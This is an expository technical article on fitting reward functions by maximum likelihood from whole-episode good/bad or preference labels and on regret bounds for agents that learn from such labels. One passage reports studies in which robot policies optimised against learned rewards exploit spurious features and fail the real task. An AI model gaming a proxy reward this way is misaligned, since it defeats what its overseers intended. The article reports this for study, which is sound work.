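# Learning a reward by maximum likelihood from labelled trajectories, then optimising a policy against it

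## Episodes, labels and the maximum-likelihood fit

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. In the textbook setting, the agent receives a number, the reward, after every action and searches for behaviour that makes the sum of the rewards large. Many tasks don't provide a reward after every action. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to fold clothes. It is unclear how to score each movement of the arm, but fairly easy to check at the end whether the folding succeeded. One remedy is to collect judgements on whole attempts and fit a reward function to them by maximum likelihood. The agent then optimises its behaviour against the fitted function, as it would against a reward specified in advance.

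An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and the *horizon* H is the number of steps in it. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The *trajectory* τ is the full sequence of states and actions, and the *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Both the policy and the environment may involve chance, so a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories. A *trajectory-level label* applies to whole trajectories rather than individual steps. It can be a *binary label*, which marks a trajectory as good (1) or bad (0), or a *preference label*, which marks the better of two trajectories.

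In a simple example, an episode has two steps, the agent chooses action A or B at each step, and nothing else happens. The order of the actions makes no difference, so AB also stands for BA. A judge labels ten episodes of each kind and calls AA good nine times, AB five times and BB once. The *value* of a policy under binary labels is the share of its episodes that the judge would label good. If these rates are the true ones, an agent that always plays A has value 0.9. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step plays AA a quarter of the time, AB half the time and BB a quarter of the time, so its value is ¼·0.9 + ½·0.5 + ¼·0.1 = 0.5.

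### Two likelihoods

The fit uses a vector of numbers describing each trajectory, the *features* φ(τ), and a vector of unknown weights θ, the *reward parameters*. The total reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum θ·φ(τ). In the example, φ counts the two actions, so φ(AA) = (2, 0), φ(AB) = (1, 1) and φ(BB) = (0, 2), and θ = (θ_A, θ_B) holds the reward for one A and for one B. Usually φ(τ) is a sum of features of each step, so the total reward is a sum of per-step rewards, the form that standard planning methods require. Chatterji and colleagues describe the most detailed version for a small environment, in which φ has one entry for every combination of step, state and action.

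For binary labels the model is

P(y = 1 | τ) = σ(θ·φ(τ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The *logistic function* σ turns any score into a probability. A score of 0 gives one half, a score of 2.2 gives about 0.9 and a score of −2.2 about 0.1. For preference labels the *Bradley–Terry model* puts the difference of two total rewards in place of the single score:

P(τ is preferred to τ′) = σ(θ·(φ(τ) − φ(τ′))).

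Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write the same probability as exp(r(τ)) / (exp(r(τ)) + exp(r(τ′))), where r(τ) is the reward summed over the steps of τ. Under this model, the judge errs often when the two trajectories' total rewards are nearly equal and rarely when they are far apart.

The preference model is algebraically the binary model with φ(τ) − φ(τ′) in place of φ(τ), so the same fitting procedure works for both. A binary label compares a trajectory with a fixed threshold, the score 0 at which good and bad are equally likely, whereas a preference label compares it only with another trajectory.

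The planning step also differs slightly. With preference labels, the agent usually maximises the expected total reward, which is the average of θ·φ(τ). With binary labels, the natural target is the average of σ(θ·φ(τ)), which is the expected share of good episodes. If each policy always produces a single trajectory, the same policy maximises both targets, because σ is increasing. If the environment is random, the best policies can differ. For example, a policy that always scores 1 produces a good episode 73 per cent of the time. A policy that scores 5 or −2 with equal probability has a higher average score, 1.5, but produces a good episode only 56 per cent of the time.

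### Origins in taste tests

Bradley and Terry published the preference model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to sensory testing, where tasters tire and find it easier to judge a few samples at a time. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compare roast pork from pigs on three diets, judging each pair five times. The strengths fitted to the first judge's choices are in the ratio 1 : 9 : 9, which gives a 90% probability that this judge prefers the second diet to the first. The second judge liked the first diet best. Fitting the pooled choices gives strengths of about 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which match neither judge's preferences. The same can happen whenever one θ is fitted to labels from several people.

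Bradley credits Zermelo with proposing the model for chess in 1929 and Ford with arriving at it independently in 1957. In all these versions, each item has its own strength, which is the exponential of what reinforcement learning calls the reward. Springall took a step towards θ·φ(τ) by making the logarithm of the strength a linear function of measured properties, a variant described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model*. This variant can score an item that has never been compared with anything, which is necessary when an agent tries new trajectories.

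Reinforcement learning researchers took up comparisons in the early 2010s. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the field a formal framework. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, worked on a problem from swarm robotics, where an expert can neither write a reward for the individual robot nor demonstrate what it should do, but can rank what it does. Their program describes a trajectory by the share of time the robot spends in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states, and scores the trajectory with a linear function of those shares. It then searches for a promising new policy and shows the result to the expert, who judges whether it beats the best attempt so far. On two simulated tasks, driving a car up a hill and dosing a cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

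Akrour and colleagues fitted the weights with a hinge loss rather than by maximum likelihood. The loss is zero once the preferred trajectory leads by at least 1 and grows linearly as the lead falls below that. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) tabulates the losses of the period, and the hinge loss is the most common. The table lists the logistic likelihood under Christiano and colleagues (2017), who used it with a neural network as the reward function.

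### The loss and its gradient

Let z = θ·φ(τ) be the score of a labelled trajectory. A good label has probability σ(z) and a bad one 1 − σ(z). If the labels are independent given the trajectories, the probability of the whole data set is the product of these terms. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the θ that makes the product largest. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns the product into a sum to minimise, the *cross-entropy loss*:

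L(θ) = −Σ [ y ln σ(z) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(z)) ].

The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). For a good label the loss is −ln σ(z), with derivative −(1 − σ(z)). For a bad label it is −ln(1 − σ(z)), with derivative σ(z). Both equal σ(z) − y. Since z changes with θ at the rate φ(τ), the chain rule gives

−∇L(θ) = Σ (y − σ(θ·φ(τ))) φ(τ).

Each episode moves θ along the episode's feature vector φ(τ), in proportion to the label minus the predicted probability. An episode that turned out better than predicted raises the weights on the features it contained. For preference labels, φ(τ) − φ(τ′) again replaces φ(τ). At the minimum, the episodes' contributions sum to zero, so the features of the good episodes add up to the total that the model predicts.

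Differentiating once more gives the matrix Σ σ′(z) φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ, where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is positive. The second derivative of the loss along any direction v in parameter space is therefore Σ σ′(z)(v·φ(τ))², a sum of squares with positive weights, which cannot be negative. The loss is therefore convex, and a descent method that reaches a point with zero gradient has found a best fit. This argument requires the score to be linear in θ, so it fails for the neural reward models introduced for games and robots.

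By the same formula, the loss is flat along v, and the data provide no information about the reward in that direction, exactly when v·φ(τ) = 0 for every labelled trajectory (or v·(φ(τ) − φ(τ′)) = 0 for every compared pair, under preferences). The formula also weights each label by σ′, which is 0.25 at a score of 0 but only 0.09 where the probability is 0.9, because a label with a nearly certain outcome provides little information. Theoretical results summarise this effect with the *curvature constant* κ, the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible scores.

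### Fitting the two-action example

At θ = (0, 0) the model gives every episode a probability of one half, so the expected number of good labels in each group of ten is five. AA has four more than expected, AB has exactly five, and BB has four fewer than expected. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore 4·(2, 0) + 0·(1, 1) − 4·(0, 2) = (8, −8), so a step along it raises the reward for A and lowers the reward for B. The gradient is zero at θ_A = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and θ_B = −ln 3 ≈ −1.10.

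| Trajectory | Features (A, B) | Good labels | Total reward at the fit | Fitted chance of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (2, 0) | 9 of 10 | 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 | 0.9 |
| AB | (1, 1) | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| BB | (0, 2) | 1 of 10 | −2 ln 3 ≈ −2.20 | 0.1 |

The loss falls from an initial 20.8 to 13.4 at the fit. It cannot reach zero because the judge gave identical episodes different labels. The fifteen good episodes contain 23 As and 7 Bs, which matches the counts predicted by the fitted probabilities. Planning is then trivial because AA has the largest total reward.

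The match in the last column is partly a coincidence, because two parameters can reproduce three rates only when the log-odds of AB lie exactly halfway between those of AA and BB. If the judge had called AB good seven times in ten, the best fit would have missed all three rates somewhat. The model cannot represent a judge who likes variety and prefers AB to both AA and BB. With these features, the total for AB is always the average of the other two, so no θ ranks it first, however many labels there are. A third feature that marks mixed episodes would fix this, but the designer would have to recognise the need for it.

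Thirty labels also leave the weights rather uncertain. The usual large-sample approximation, which inverts the matrix of second derivatives, gives θ_A a standard error of about 0.44 against an estimate of 1.10. Wirth and colleagues remark that a policy built directly on the maximum-likelihood estimate ignores this uncertainty. Ignoring it does no harm when AA leads by so much, but the uncertainty matters more for an agent that decides which episodes to try next. Such agents often plan with a confidence set around the estimate.

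With preference labels instead of binary ones, suppose the judge compares AA with AB ten times and prefers AA nine times. The feature difference is (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1), so the likelihood depends only on θ_A − θ_B, and the fit is θ_A − θ_B = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The pair (ln 3, −ln 3) satisfies this, but so do (ln 9, 0) and (100 + ln 9, 100). All three give AA the largest total reward, so the plan stays the same.

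### Labels that agree too well

The maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. Suppose the agent has so far played only AA, and the judge has labelled all ten episodes good. The log-likelihood is then 10 ln σ(2θ_A), which is −1.27 at θ_A = 1 and −0.02 at θ_A = 3. It keeps increasing towards 0 as θ_A grows but never reaches it, so no finite θ_A maximises the likelihood.

Other episodes can keep the best fit finite. Adding the earlier labels, with AB good five times in ten and BB once in ten, gives a best fit at about θ_A = 1.64 and θ_B = −1.34. A very large θ_A would make the five bad AB episodes extremely unlikely, and lowering θ_B to compensate would make the one good BB episode extremely unlikely. If that BB episode had also been labelled bad, there would be no finite best fit, because moving θ along (1, −1) would keep pushing the probability of a good label towards one for AA and zero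 for BB, while AB stayed at one half.

Statisticians call this *separation*. A direction v separates the labels if v·φ is at least zero for every good trajectory, at most zero for every bad one, and nonzero for at least one trajectory. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that the maximum-likelihood estimate has an infinite component exactly when such a direction exists, and *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) starts from this result. Ford gave the corresponding condition for a tournament of separate items. A unique finite estimate exists if, for every division of the items into two groups, each group beats the other at least once. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains that if group A wins all its comparisons with group B, doubling the strength of every item in A always raises the likelihood.

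Bradley thought that such cases seldom arise in applications, but they can occur even in large samples. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* reports infinite estimates in a closely related model with about 5.5 million observations and 37 variables. Such cases are also easy to miss, because standard software stops iterating at some point and prints a finite number. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) shows logistic regression output with a coefficient of 15.98 and a standard error of 602.91. Neither figure means much, except as a sign that the likelihood is almost flat there.

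The common remedy is a penalty on the size of θ. Chatterji and colleagues add ½‖θ‖², half the sum of the squared parameters, to the loss. The penalised loss is strictly convex and always has exactly one minimum. With ten good AA episodes and no other data, the minimum is at θ_A ≈ 1.32, a predicted success rate of 93 per cent, and at θ_B = 0, since no label gives information about B. The penalty also shrinks estimates when no shrinkage is needed, lowering θ_A from 1.10 to 0.89 on the original thirty labels. This effect weakens as data accumulate, and with three hundred labels in the same proportions the estimate is 1.07. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) studies a different penalty, which Firth introduced to reduce the bias of the estimate and which also keeps it finite, and uses it to estimate the strengths of basketball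 teams.

A maximum-likelihood fit can be finite and still rank responses wrongly. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for language models, where an episode is a single response to a prompt. There are N prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always truly better. For all but one prompt, the two responses differ only in the first of two features. For the remaining prompt they differ in both, and the second feature makes the first response better. A learner that samples T prompts at random, with T far below N, will probably never draw that prompt, and in this example its labels will probably all agree. The fit is then finite only because the length of θ is bounded. Since the labels carry no information about the second feature, the fit gives it zero weight and puts the full length of θ on the first.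 It therefore ranks the two responses to the remaining prompt the wrong way round. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N.

### What the labels leave open

Even unlimited data may not single out one reward function. Under preference labels, a constant added to every total cancels in the difference. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, therefore state their guarantees in terms of comparison probabilities, which the shift does not change. Das and colleagues instead fix the constant by requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero. In the two-action example, this convention selects (ln 3, −ln 3), the same weights as the binary fit. The weights match because the binary labels are symmetric, and preferences alone could not have shown that AB is exactly on the threshold between good and bad.

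The constant c is harmless as long as it raises the total reward of every available trajectory equally. Adding c to both θ_A and θ_B raises the total for each two-step episode by 2c, so their ranking doesn't change. If the agent could end the episode after one step, the short episode would gain only c, and a large enough c would make any long episode score higher than any short one. Only comparisons between episodes of different lengths would determine c.

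Different step rewards can also produce the same totals. If the two-action example has four parameters, one for each action at each step, then adding 1 to both rewards at the first step and subtracting 1 from both at the second leaves the totals of AA, AB, BA and BB unchanged. The change can't be detected from either kind of trajectory-level label, and it doesn't affect any choice among these trajectories.

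In an environment with many states, the analogous freedom is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from state s to state s′. Here Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, and γ is the factor that discounts rewards at each step. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's contribution. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to two freedoms. One is potential shaping with the same value of Φ at every starting state. The other is that transitions no trajectory can reach may have any reward. Neither affects which policies are optimal in the environment that produced the data.

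For a linear reward, a parameter change v that the labels cannot detect is harmless for planning if v·φ(τ) is the same for all trajectories the agent could produce from a given start, and can do harm otherwise. With the four-parameter reward, suppose the judge has seen only AA and BB. The labels then fix the total reward of each, but not how the reward for AA divides between its two steps. One division puts AB far below AA and another puts it far above, yet both give the labels the same likelihood. A planner that uses the second will play AB with no evidence for it. Labels on AB and BA would prevent this by fixing their totals too.

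Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons from a judge who never errs reveal less than noisy ones, because they give only the order of the trajectories. Suppose the best trajectory has a total reward of 2 and the worst a total of 0, and the agent must choose between taking the middle one for certain and tossing a fair coin between the best and the worst. The coin toss is worth 1 on average, so the better choice depends on whether the middle total is above or below 1, which can't be determined from the ranking alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often the judge errs shows how far apart the totals are. Faultless labels are also separable, so in a penalised fit to them the distances between totals come largely from the penalty.

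Changing the environment also removes the protection. Once the agent can reach transitions that were out of reach when people labelled the data, the arbitrary rewards on those transitions begin to affect the policy. A similar problem arises even in a fixed environment when the labelled trajectories cover only part of what the agent could do. Tien and colleagues trained reward functions on 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, and optimised a policy against each. In one task a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and nearly all the labelled trajectories approach the mouth from the front. On those, the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicts the labels about as well as the true distance. The learned reward relied on the signed distance and ranked 97.6 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly. The policy optimised against it moved the spoon towards the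 head and even behind it, and succeeded in 60 per cent of episodes, compared with 99 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. In a task where the robot scratches an itch, the learned reward ranked 92.8 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, but its policy succeeded in about 1 per cent of episodes, compared with 97 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. Each learned reward scored its own failing policy above the one trained on the true reward, so the optimiser had succeeded in raising the learned reward, and it did so by finding trajectories unlike any that were labelled.

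## One good-or-bad label per episode in an unknown environment

The rewards that Tien and colleagues fitted failed on unlabelled trajectories. An agent that collects labels while it learns can get the missing labels itself by running episodes of the kind it is unsure about. Any of these episodes may turn out badly, so the agent has to choose which uncertainties are worth resolving.

Chatterji and colleagues analysed a simple version of this problem. The reward parameters θ and the environment's response to actions are both unknown, and the agent receives one binary label at the end of each episode. Its *regret* is the total value it loses over N episodes compared with playing the best policy every time. They proved that regret can grow more slowly than N, so the average regret per episode tends to zero.

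### When the label is a number

The problem is easier if the judge reports a total instead of a verdict. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that each pair of a state and an action has an unknown average reward. The agent sees the states and actions of its episode, and at the end it sees the sum of the noisy rewards. Let φ(τ) count the visits to each pair and let θ list the average rewards. The label y is then θ·φ(τ) plus noise, and estimating θ is linear regression. Penalised least squares has the closed-form solution

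θ̂ = M⁻¹ Σ y φ(τ), with M = λI + Σ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and I the identity matrix. The matrix M records how much data the agent has in each direction of feature space. For a feature vector v, the quantity u(v) = √(vᵀM⁻¹v) is small if past episodes contained a lot of v and large if they contained little. In the two-action example, suppose the agent has played AA ten times and λ = 2. Then M has 42 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives u = 0.31 for AA, 0.72 for AB and 1.41 for BB.

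Efroni and colleagues proved that, with high probability and in every episode, the true θ lies in the *confidence set*

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ − θ̂) ≤ ℓ².

The set is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate and narrower in directions with more data. Its radius ℓ is of order √(|S||A|H) up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The highest total reward that any θ in the ellipsoid assigns to v is θ̂·v + ℓ·u(v). An agent that plans by *optimism* picks the policy whose average feature vector maximises this sum. If the agent knows how the environment responds to actions, its regret is of order |S||A|H√N.

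No curvature constant κ appears here, because the size of the noise doesn't depend on the size of the total. A label on an excellent episode is as informative as a label on a mediocre one. Planning is harder than fitting, because the term u(v) is not a sum of per-step terms. Standard planning methods therefore can't handle it, and maximising it exactly is computationally hard. Efroni and colleagues avoid this problem by posterior sampling, which plans with one randomly drawn θ but gives a larger bound. When the agent must also learn the environment, their bound is of order |S|²|A|^(3/2)H^(3/2)√N.

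Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tightened these results by a factor of √H for known transitions in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) extends the setting from small tables of states to larger environments described by features. If the agent sees only the total reward and not the states and actions behind it, its regret grows exponentially with H in the worst case, according to a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*.

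### The fit and its error bound

Efroni and colleagues left open what happens if the label passes through a nonlinear function, and Chatterji and colleagues answered the question for the logistic function. Chatterji and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most 1 and that θ has length at most B, which the agent knows, so all scores lie between −B and B.

Before episode t the agent makes the penalised fit to all labels so far, which gives the estimate θ̂_t. It also keeps the *design matrix*

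Σ_t = κI + Σ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over past episodes. This is the matrix M from the numerical case with κ in place of λ. The curvature constant κ follows from

1/σ′(z) = e^z + e^(−z) + 2,

which is largest at the ends of the range. If some trajectory has a feature vector of length 1, then κ = e^B + e^(−B) + 2. Chatterji and colleagues state that κ is at most exp(B), which drops two terms. At B = 1 the exact value is 5.09, against 2.72 for exp(B). The slip amounts to a factor of at most 4 and leaves their theorems intact, since they state those in terms of κ. The exponential growth is the real difficulty. κ is about 150 at B = 5 and about 22,000 at B = 10.

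The second derivative of the loss shows how κ enters the error bound. With the penalty included, the matrix of second derivatives is I + Σ σ′(z)φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ. Each σ′(z) is at least 1/κ, so this matrix is at least Σ_t/κ in every direction. Inverting it gives the approximate variance of the estimate, and the standard error of the score θ̂_t·φ(τ) is therefore at most √κ·u_t(τ), where

u_t(τ) = √(φ(τ)ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ φ(τ))

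is the length of φ(τ) measured in the inverse of Σ_t. The rigorous version has an extra factor β_t. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every episode and every trajectory at once, the predicted chance of a good label differs from the true chance by at most

√κ · β_t · u_t(τ).

The factor is β_t = (1 + B + ρ_t(√(1+B) + ρ_t))^(3/2), where ρ_t = d ln(4 + 4t/d) + 2 ln(N/δ) + ½ and d is the number of features. It grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, but roughly as the cube of the number of features.

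Chatterji and colleagues adapted this bound from *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (Russac, Faury and colleagues, 2020). A bandit is a decision problem with a single step, such as choosing which advertisement to show. Earlier bounds required the agent either to move its estimate back into the ball of radius B, which could mean solving a hard non-convex problem, or to act at random for a long initial period. Russac and colleagues give an example with click rates below one per cent, where κ is about 1,000 and the random period would last about a million rounds. Their own bound applies directly to the penalised fit. It relies on the slope of the logistic function not changing abruptly, which holds because |σ″| never exceeds σ′.

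### The plan for the next episode

The agent must also learn the *transitions*, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. It estimates them by counting. If it has taken action a in state s on n occasions and arrived in s′ on m of them, its estimate is m/n. For pairs it has never tried, it assumes that all next states are equally likely. To allow for errors in these estimates, it gives each pair a bonus

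ξ(s, a) = min{2, 4√(L/n)}.

Here L is a logarithmic term that grows roughly in proportion to H + |S|. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and H = 10, over 10,000 episodes and with δ = 0.05, L is about 226, and the bonus drops below its cap of 2 only after about 900 visits. L is this large partly because the label applies to the whole trajectory. How good it is to arrive in a state depends on everything that happened earlier in the episode, so the estimate has to be accurate for all possible histories at once.

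Errors in the transition estimates don't contaminate the reward fit, since the fit uses the trajectory that actually occurred. The agent brings the two together only when it plans. It assigns each trajectory the optimistic reward

min{σ(θ̂_t·φ(τ)) + √κ·β_t·u_t(τ), 1} + Σ ξ(s_h, a_h),

with the last sum running over all steps but the final one. It then looks for the policy with the highest average optimistic reward under the estimated transitions, plays one episode with it, and receives a label. The new trajectory and label go into the fit, the design matrix and the counts, and the cycle starts again. In the very first episode it acts at random.

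### Why the bonus leads to exploration

An agent that plans with the estimate alone can get stuck on the worse of two policies. In one example, each policy always produces the same trajectory, with feature vector (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. The judge calls the first trajectory good 60 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. The second has a one in ten chance of getting a bad label on its first trial, and the penalised fit then predicts a success rate of only 40 per cent for it. If the estimate for the first policy has settled near 60 per cent by then, the agent won't try the second again. It loses 0.3 in every remaining episode and collects no label that could correct the mistake.

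With the error bound, a policy that has been played n times gets a bonus of β_t√(κ/(κ+n)). The bonus shrinks for the policy in use and stays the same or rises slightly with β_t for the neglected one, until the neglected policy has the higher optimistic reward and the agent tries it again. If the labels are good, the agent keeps playing it, and if they are bad, the bonus shrinks and the agent stops playing it, now with better evidence than before.

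The regret proof follows the same reasoning. As long as the bounds hold, the optimistic value of the best policy is at least its true value, and the policy the agent chooses has an optimistic value at least as high. The agent's loss in an episode is therefore at most the gap between the optimistic and true values of the policy it played, which the bonuses limit. A large loss requires a large bonus, and playing an episode with a large bonus makes later bonuses smaller. In a single direction, u_t² takes the values 1/κ, 1/(κ+1), 1/(κ+2) and so on, whose sum over N episodes grows like ln N. With d directions, the sum is at most about 2d ln(1 + N/(κd)). The sum of the u_t is then at most √N times the square root of this bound, which gives the √N in the regret.

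The theorem establishes how regret grows, but its β_t is too large to use in practice. In the example with two policies, B = 2.3 is large enough and gives κ ≈ 12. For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, β_t starts above 25,000 and ends near 95,000. The optimistic reward of both policies therefore stays at its cap of 1 for all 10,000 episodes, and the labels have no influence on which policy is chosen. Even if one policy were played in every episode, its bonus would take tens of trillions of episodes to fall below 1. Anyone who wanted to run the algorithm would have to replace β_t with a much smaller number chosen by trial.

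### A best policy that needs memory

In standard reinforcement learning, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the step number. Chatterji and colleagues maximise the chance of a good label, and under that objective there may be no such policy, even if the score is a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose the last decision in an episode is between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble that ends in a state worth +2 or −2 with equal probability, and the agent reaches this decision with a running total of either −2 or +2.

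| Running total | Chance of a good label with the sure 0 | Chance of a good label with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | σ(−2) = 0.119 | ½σ(0) + ½σ(−4) = 0.259 |
| +2 | σ(2) = 0.881 | ½σ(4) + ½σ(0) = 0.741 |

An agent that is behind should gamble, because the sure option will probably leave it with a bad episode, while an agent that is ahead should take the sure option to protect its lead. Both make the decision in the same state, so a policy that ignores the past can't treat them differently. If the two totals are equally likely, a policy with memory produces a good episode 57 per cent of the time. Always gambling, never gambling and any random mixture of the two give exactly 50 per cent.

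Du and colleagues fit the same logistic model but avoid the issue by maximising the expected total reward instead. Memory doesn't help with this objective, and ordinary planning methods suffice. Both options in the table add 0 to the total on average, so their agent would be indifferent between them. The right objective depends on what the label stands for. If a good label means that the clothes are folded, the agent should maximise the chance of a good label. If the label is only a rough measure of some underlying quality, the total is the better target. Du and colleagues note that their regret bounds can't be compared directly with those of Chatterji and colleagues, because the two kinds of regret measure different losses.

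### Two regret bounds and the price of a planner

For the algorithm described so far, Chatterji and colleagues proved that, up to constants and logarithms, regret is at most

[H√((H+|S|)|S||A|) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))]·√N + (H+|S|)H|S||A|.

The first two terms in the bracket come from learning the transitions, and the third, which is the largest, comes from learning the reward. For comparison, the best achievable regret with a reward after every step is of order √(H|S||A|N). Regret can never exceed N, so the bound is informative only when N is larger than about κd⁷, which for twenty features is more than a billion times κ. The dependence on κ is partly inherent in the problem, since Du and colleagues proved for their own objective that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor.

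This bound also assumes that the agent can find the policy with the highest optimistic reward, and Chatterji and colleagues know of no efficient way to do so. If features add up over steps, the agent could handle the score alone by tracking its running total. But the bonus u_t(τ) depends on the whole accumulated feature vector, and the number of possible vectors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

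The second algorithm replaces u_t(τ) with the same quantity computed from each step's features and summed over steps. By the triangle inequality, this sum is never smaller than u_t(τ), so the plan remains optimistic. But it may be much larger, and inflated bonuses make the agent waste episodes. The inflation factor is at most √H times the square root of the ratio between the best-explored and worst-explored directions in Σ_t. To keep this ratio small, the agent must continue exploring every direction, and the environment must allow it to do so.

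The *explorability assumption* guarantees that it does. It has two parts:

- Features that belong to different steps are orthogonal, meaning that φ_h(s, a)·φ_h′(s′, a′) = 0 whenever h and h′ differ.
- For every direction v of length 1, some policy has average features with a component of at least ω along v, where ω is a fixed positive number.

The second part excludes the most detailed encoding, which has one entry for every combination of step, state and action, whenever episodes have more than one step. Moving a fixed amount of reward from one step to another leaves every episode's total unchanged, so v·φ(τ) is zero under every policy for any v that makes such a shift. A smaller encoding can rule out these shifts. In the two-action example, an encoding with one feature per step, equal to 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, meets both conditions with ω ≈ 0.71 and can still represent the fitted scores.

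Under this assumption, the agent first builds an exploration policy without using labels. It finds the direction v in which it has the least data, then runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with v·φ_h(s, a) as the reward, which it can compute itself. It repeats this until its policies cover all directions, then mixes them in equal shares. After that, it plays the mixture in episode t with probability t^(−1/3) and the optimistic plan otherwise.

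The exponent balances two costs. The exploratory episodes number about N^(2/3) in total, and each may lose up to 1. They also ensure that even the worst-explored direction has data from about N^(2/3) episodes. The best-explored direction has data from at most N, so the ratio between the two is about N^(1/3). Its square root, N^(1/6), multiplies the earlier √N, which makes N^(2/3) again. The leading term of the full bound is

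(√(κH)·d/ω)·(d³ + B^(3/2))·N^(2/3).

Cutting the agent's average loss to a tenth of its present value takes a hundred times as many episodes under the first bound and a thousand times as many under the second.

In exchange, the agent can compute a nearly optimal plan in polynomial time. The planner works backwards from the last step, as ordinary planning does, but its table has an entry for every combination of the state and three running totals (the score, the error bounds and the transition bonuses). It rounds each total to a grid of width ε/(6H²), where ε is the loss in value that the agent will accept. The method is still impractical because the table is so large. With H = 30 and ε = 0.1, a grid wide enough to cover just the transition bonuses has about six million points. Using a grid of that size for each of the three totals gives more than 10²⁰ entries for each state and step.

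### The grid experiment

Chatterji and colleagues include one experiment, on a grid of 10 by 15 points with H = 30. The agent and its goal start each episode at random points. The label is 1 if the agent spends the last three steps at the goal or at a point next to it, and 0 otherwise. This label depends on several steps together, so no reward that scores each position separately can reproduce it exactly. A small neural network receives the coordinates of the agent and the goal and chooses each move. Chatterji and colleagues report that the network learned a good policy, and they show a learning curve averaged over 40 runs.

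The experiment did not test their algorithm. It trained the network with a policy gradient on the raw labels, a method that makes the actions of good episodes more likely without fitting a reward. It used no estimate of θ, design matrix or bonus. The result does show that one bit per episode can be enough to learn this task. The random starting positions presumably helped, since an untrained agent that starts near its goal will sometimes succeed by luck. Efroni and colleagues warn that policy gradients without an exploration bonus can need exponentially many episodes in tasks where such luck is rare.

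### Graded scores

A judge who can tell good from bad can often give a mark as well. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the method to scores from 0 to K−1. Each score i has its own parameter vector θ_i, and the model is

P(y = i | τ) = exp(θ_i·φ(τ)) / Σ_j exp(θ_j·φ(τ)).

With K = 2 this is the logistic model again, with θ_1 − θ_0 in place of θ. The loss is still convex, and the agent maximises the expected score. As in the binary case, the best policy may need memory. The model treats the scores as separate categories and does not encode that a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 0, so it has K times as many parameters to fit. A model with a single θ and K−1 thresholds would use the order, but it would assume that the same features matter at every level.

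Elahi and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √N for known transitions, but the proof assumes a condition that their model can't meet. The bound divides by the smallest eigenvalue of a data matrix, and they assume this eigenvalue is bounded away from zero. Adding the same vector to every θ_i leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data contain no information in that direction and the eigenvalue is exactly zero. Fixing θ_0 at zero would repair this, but the condition would still require every remaining direction to keep receiving a constant share of the data, which may not happen once an agent settles on good trajectories.

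Their bonus also differs from that of Chatterji and colleagues because it depends on the number of episodes but not on the trajectory. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's score doesn't change which one is best, except where the sum reaches the maximum score of K−1. In their experiments the bonus is 10/√n after n episodes. At the hundredth episode it equals 1, so with K = 4, all trajectories with an estimated score of 2 or more reach the maximum of 3 and look equally good. The bonus can therefore make the agent less selective among promising trajectories, but it doesn't direct the agent towards those whose scores are most uncertain.

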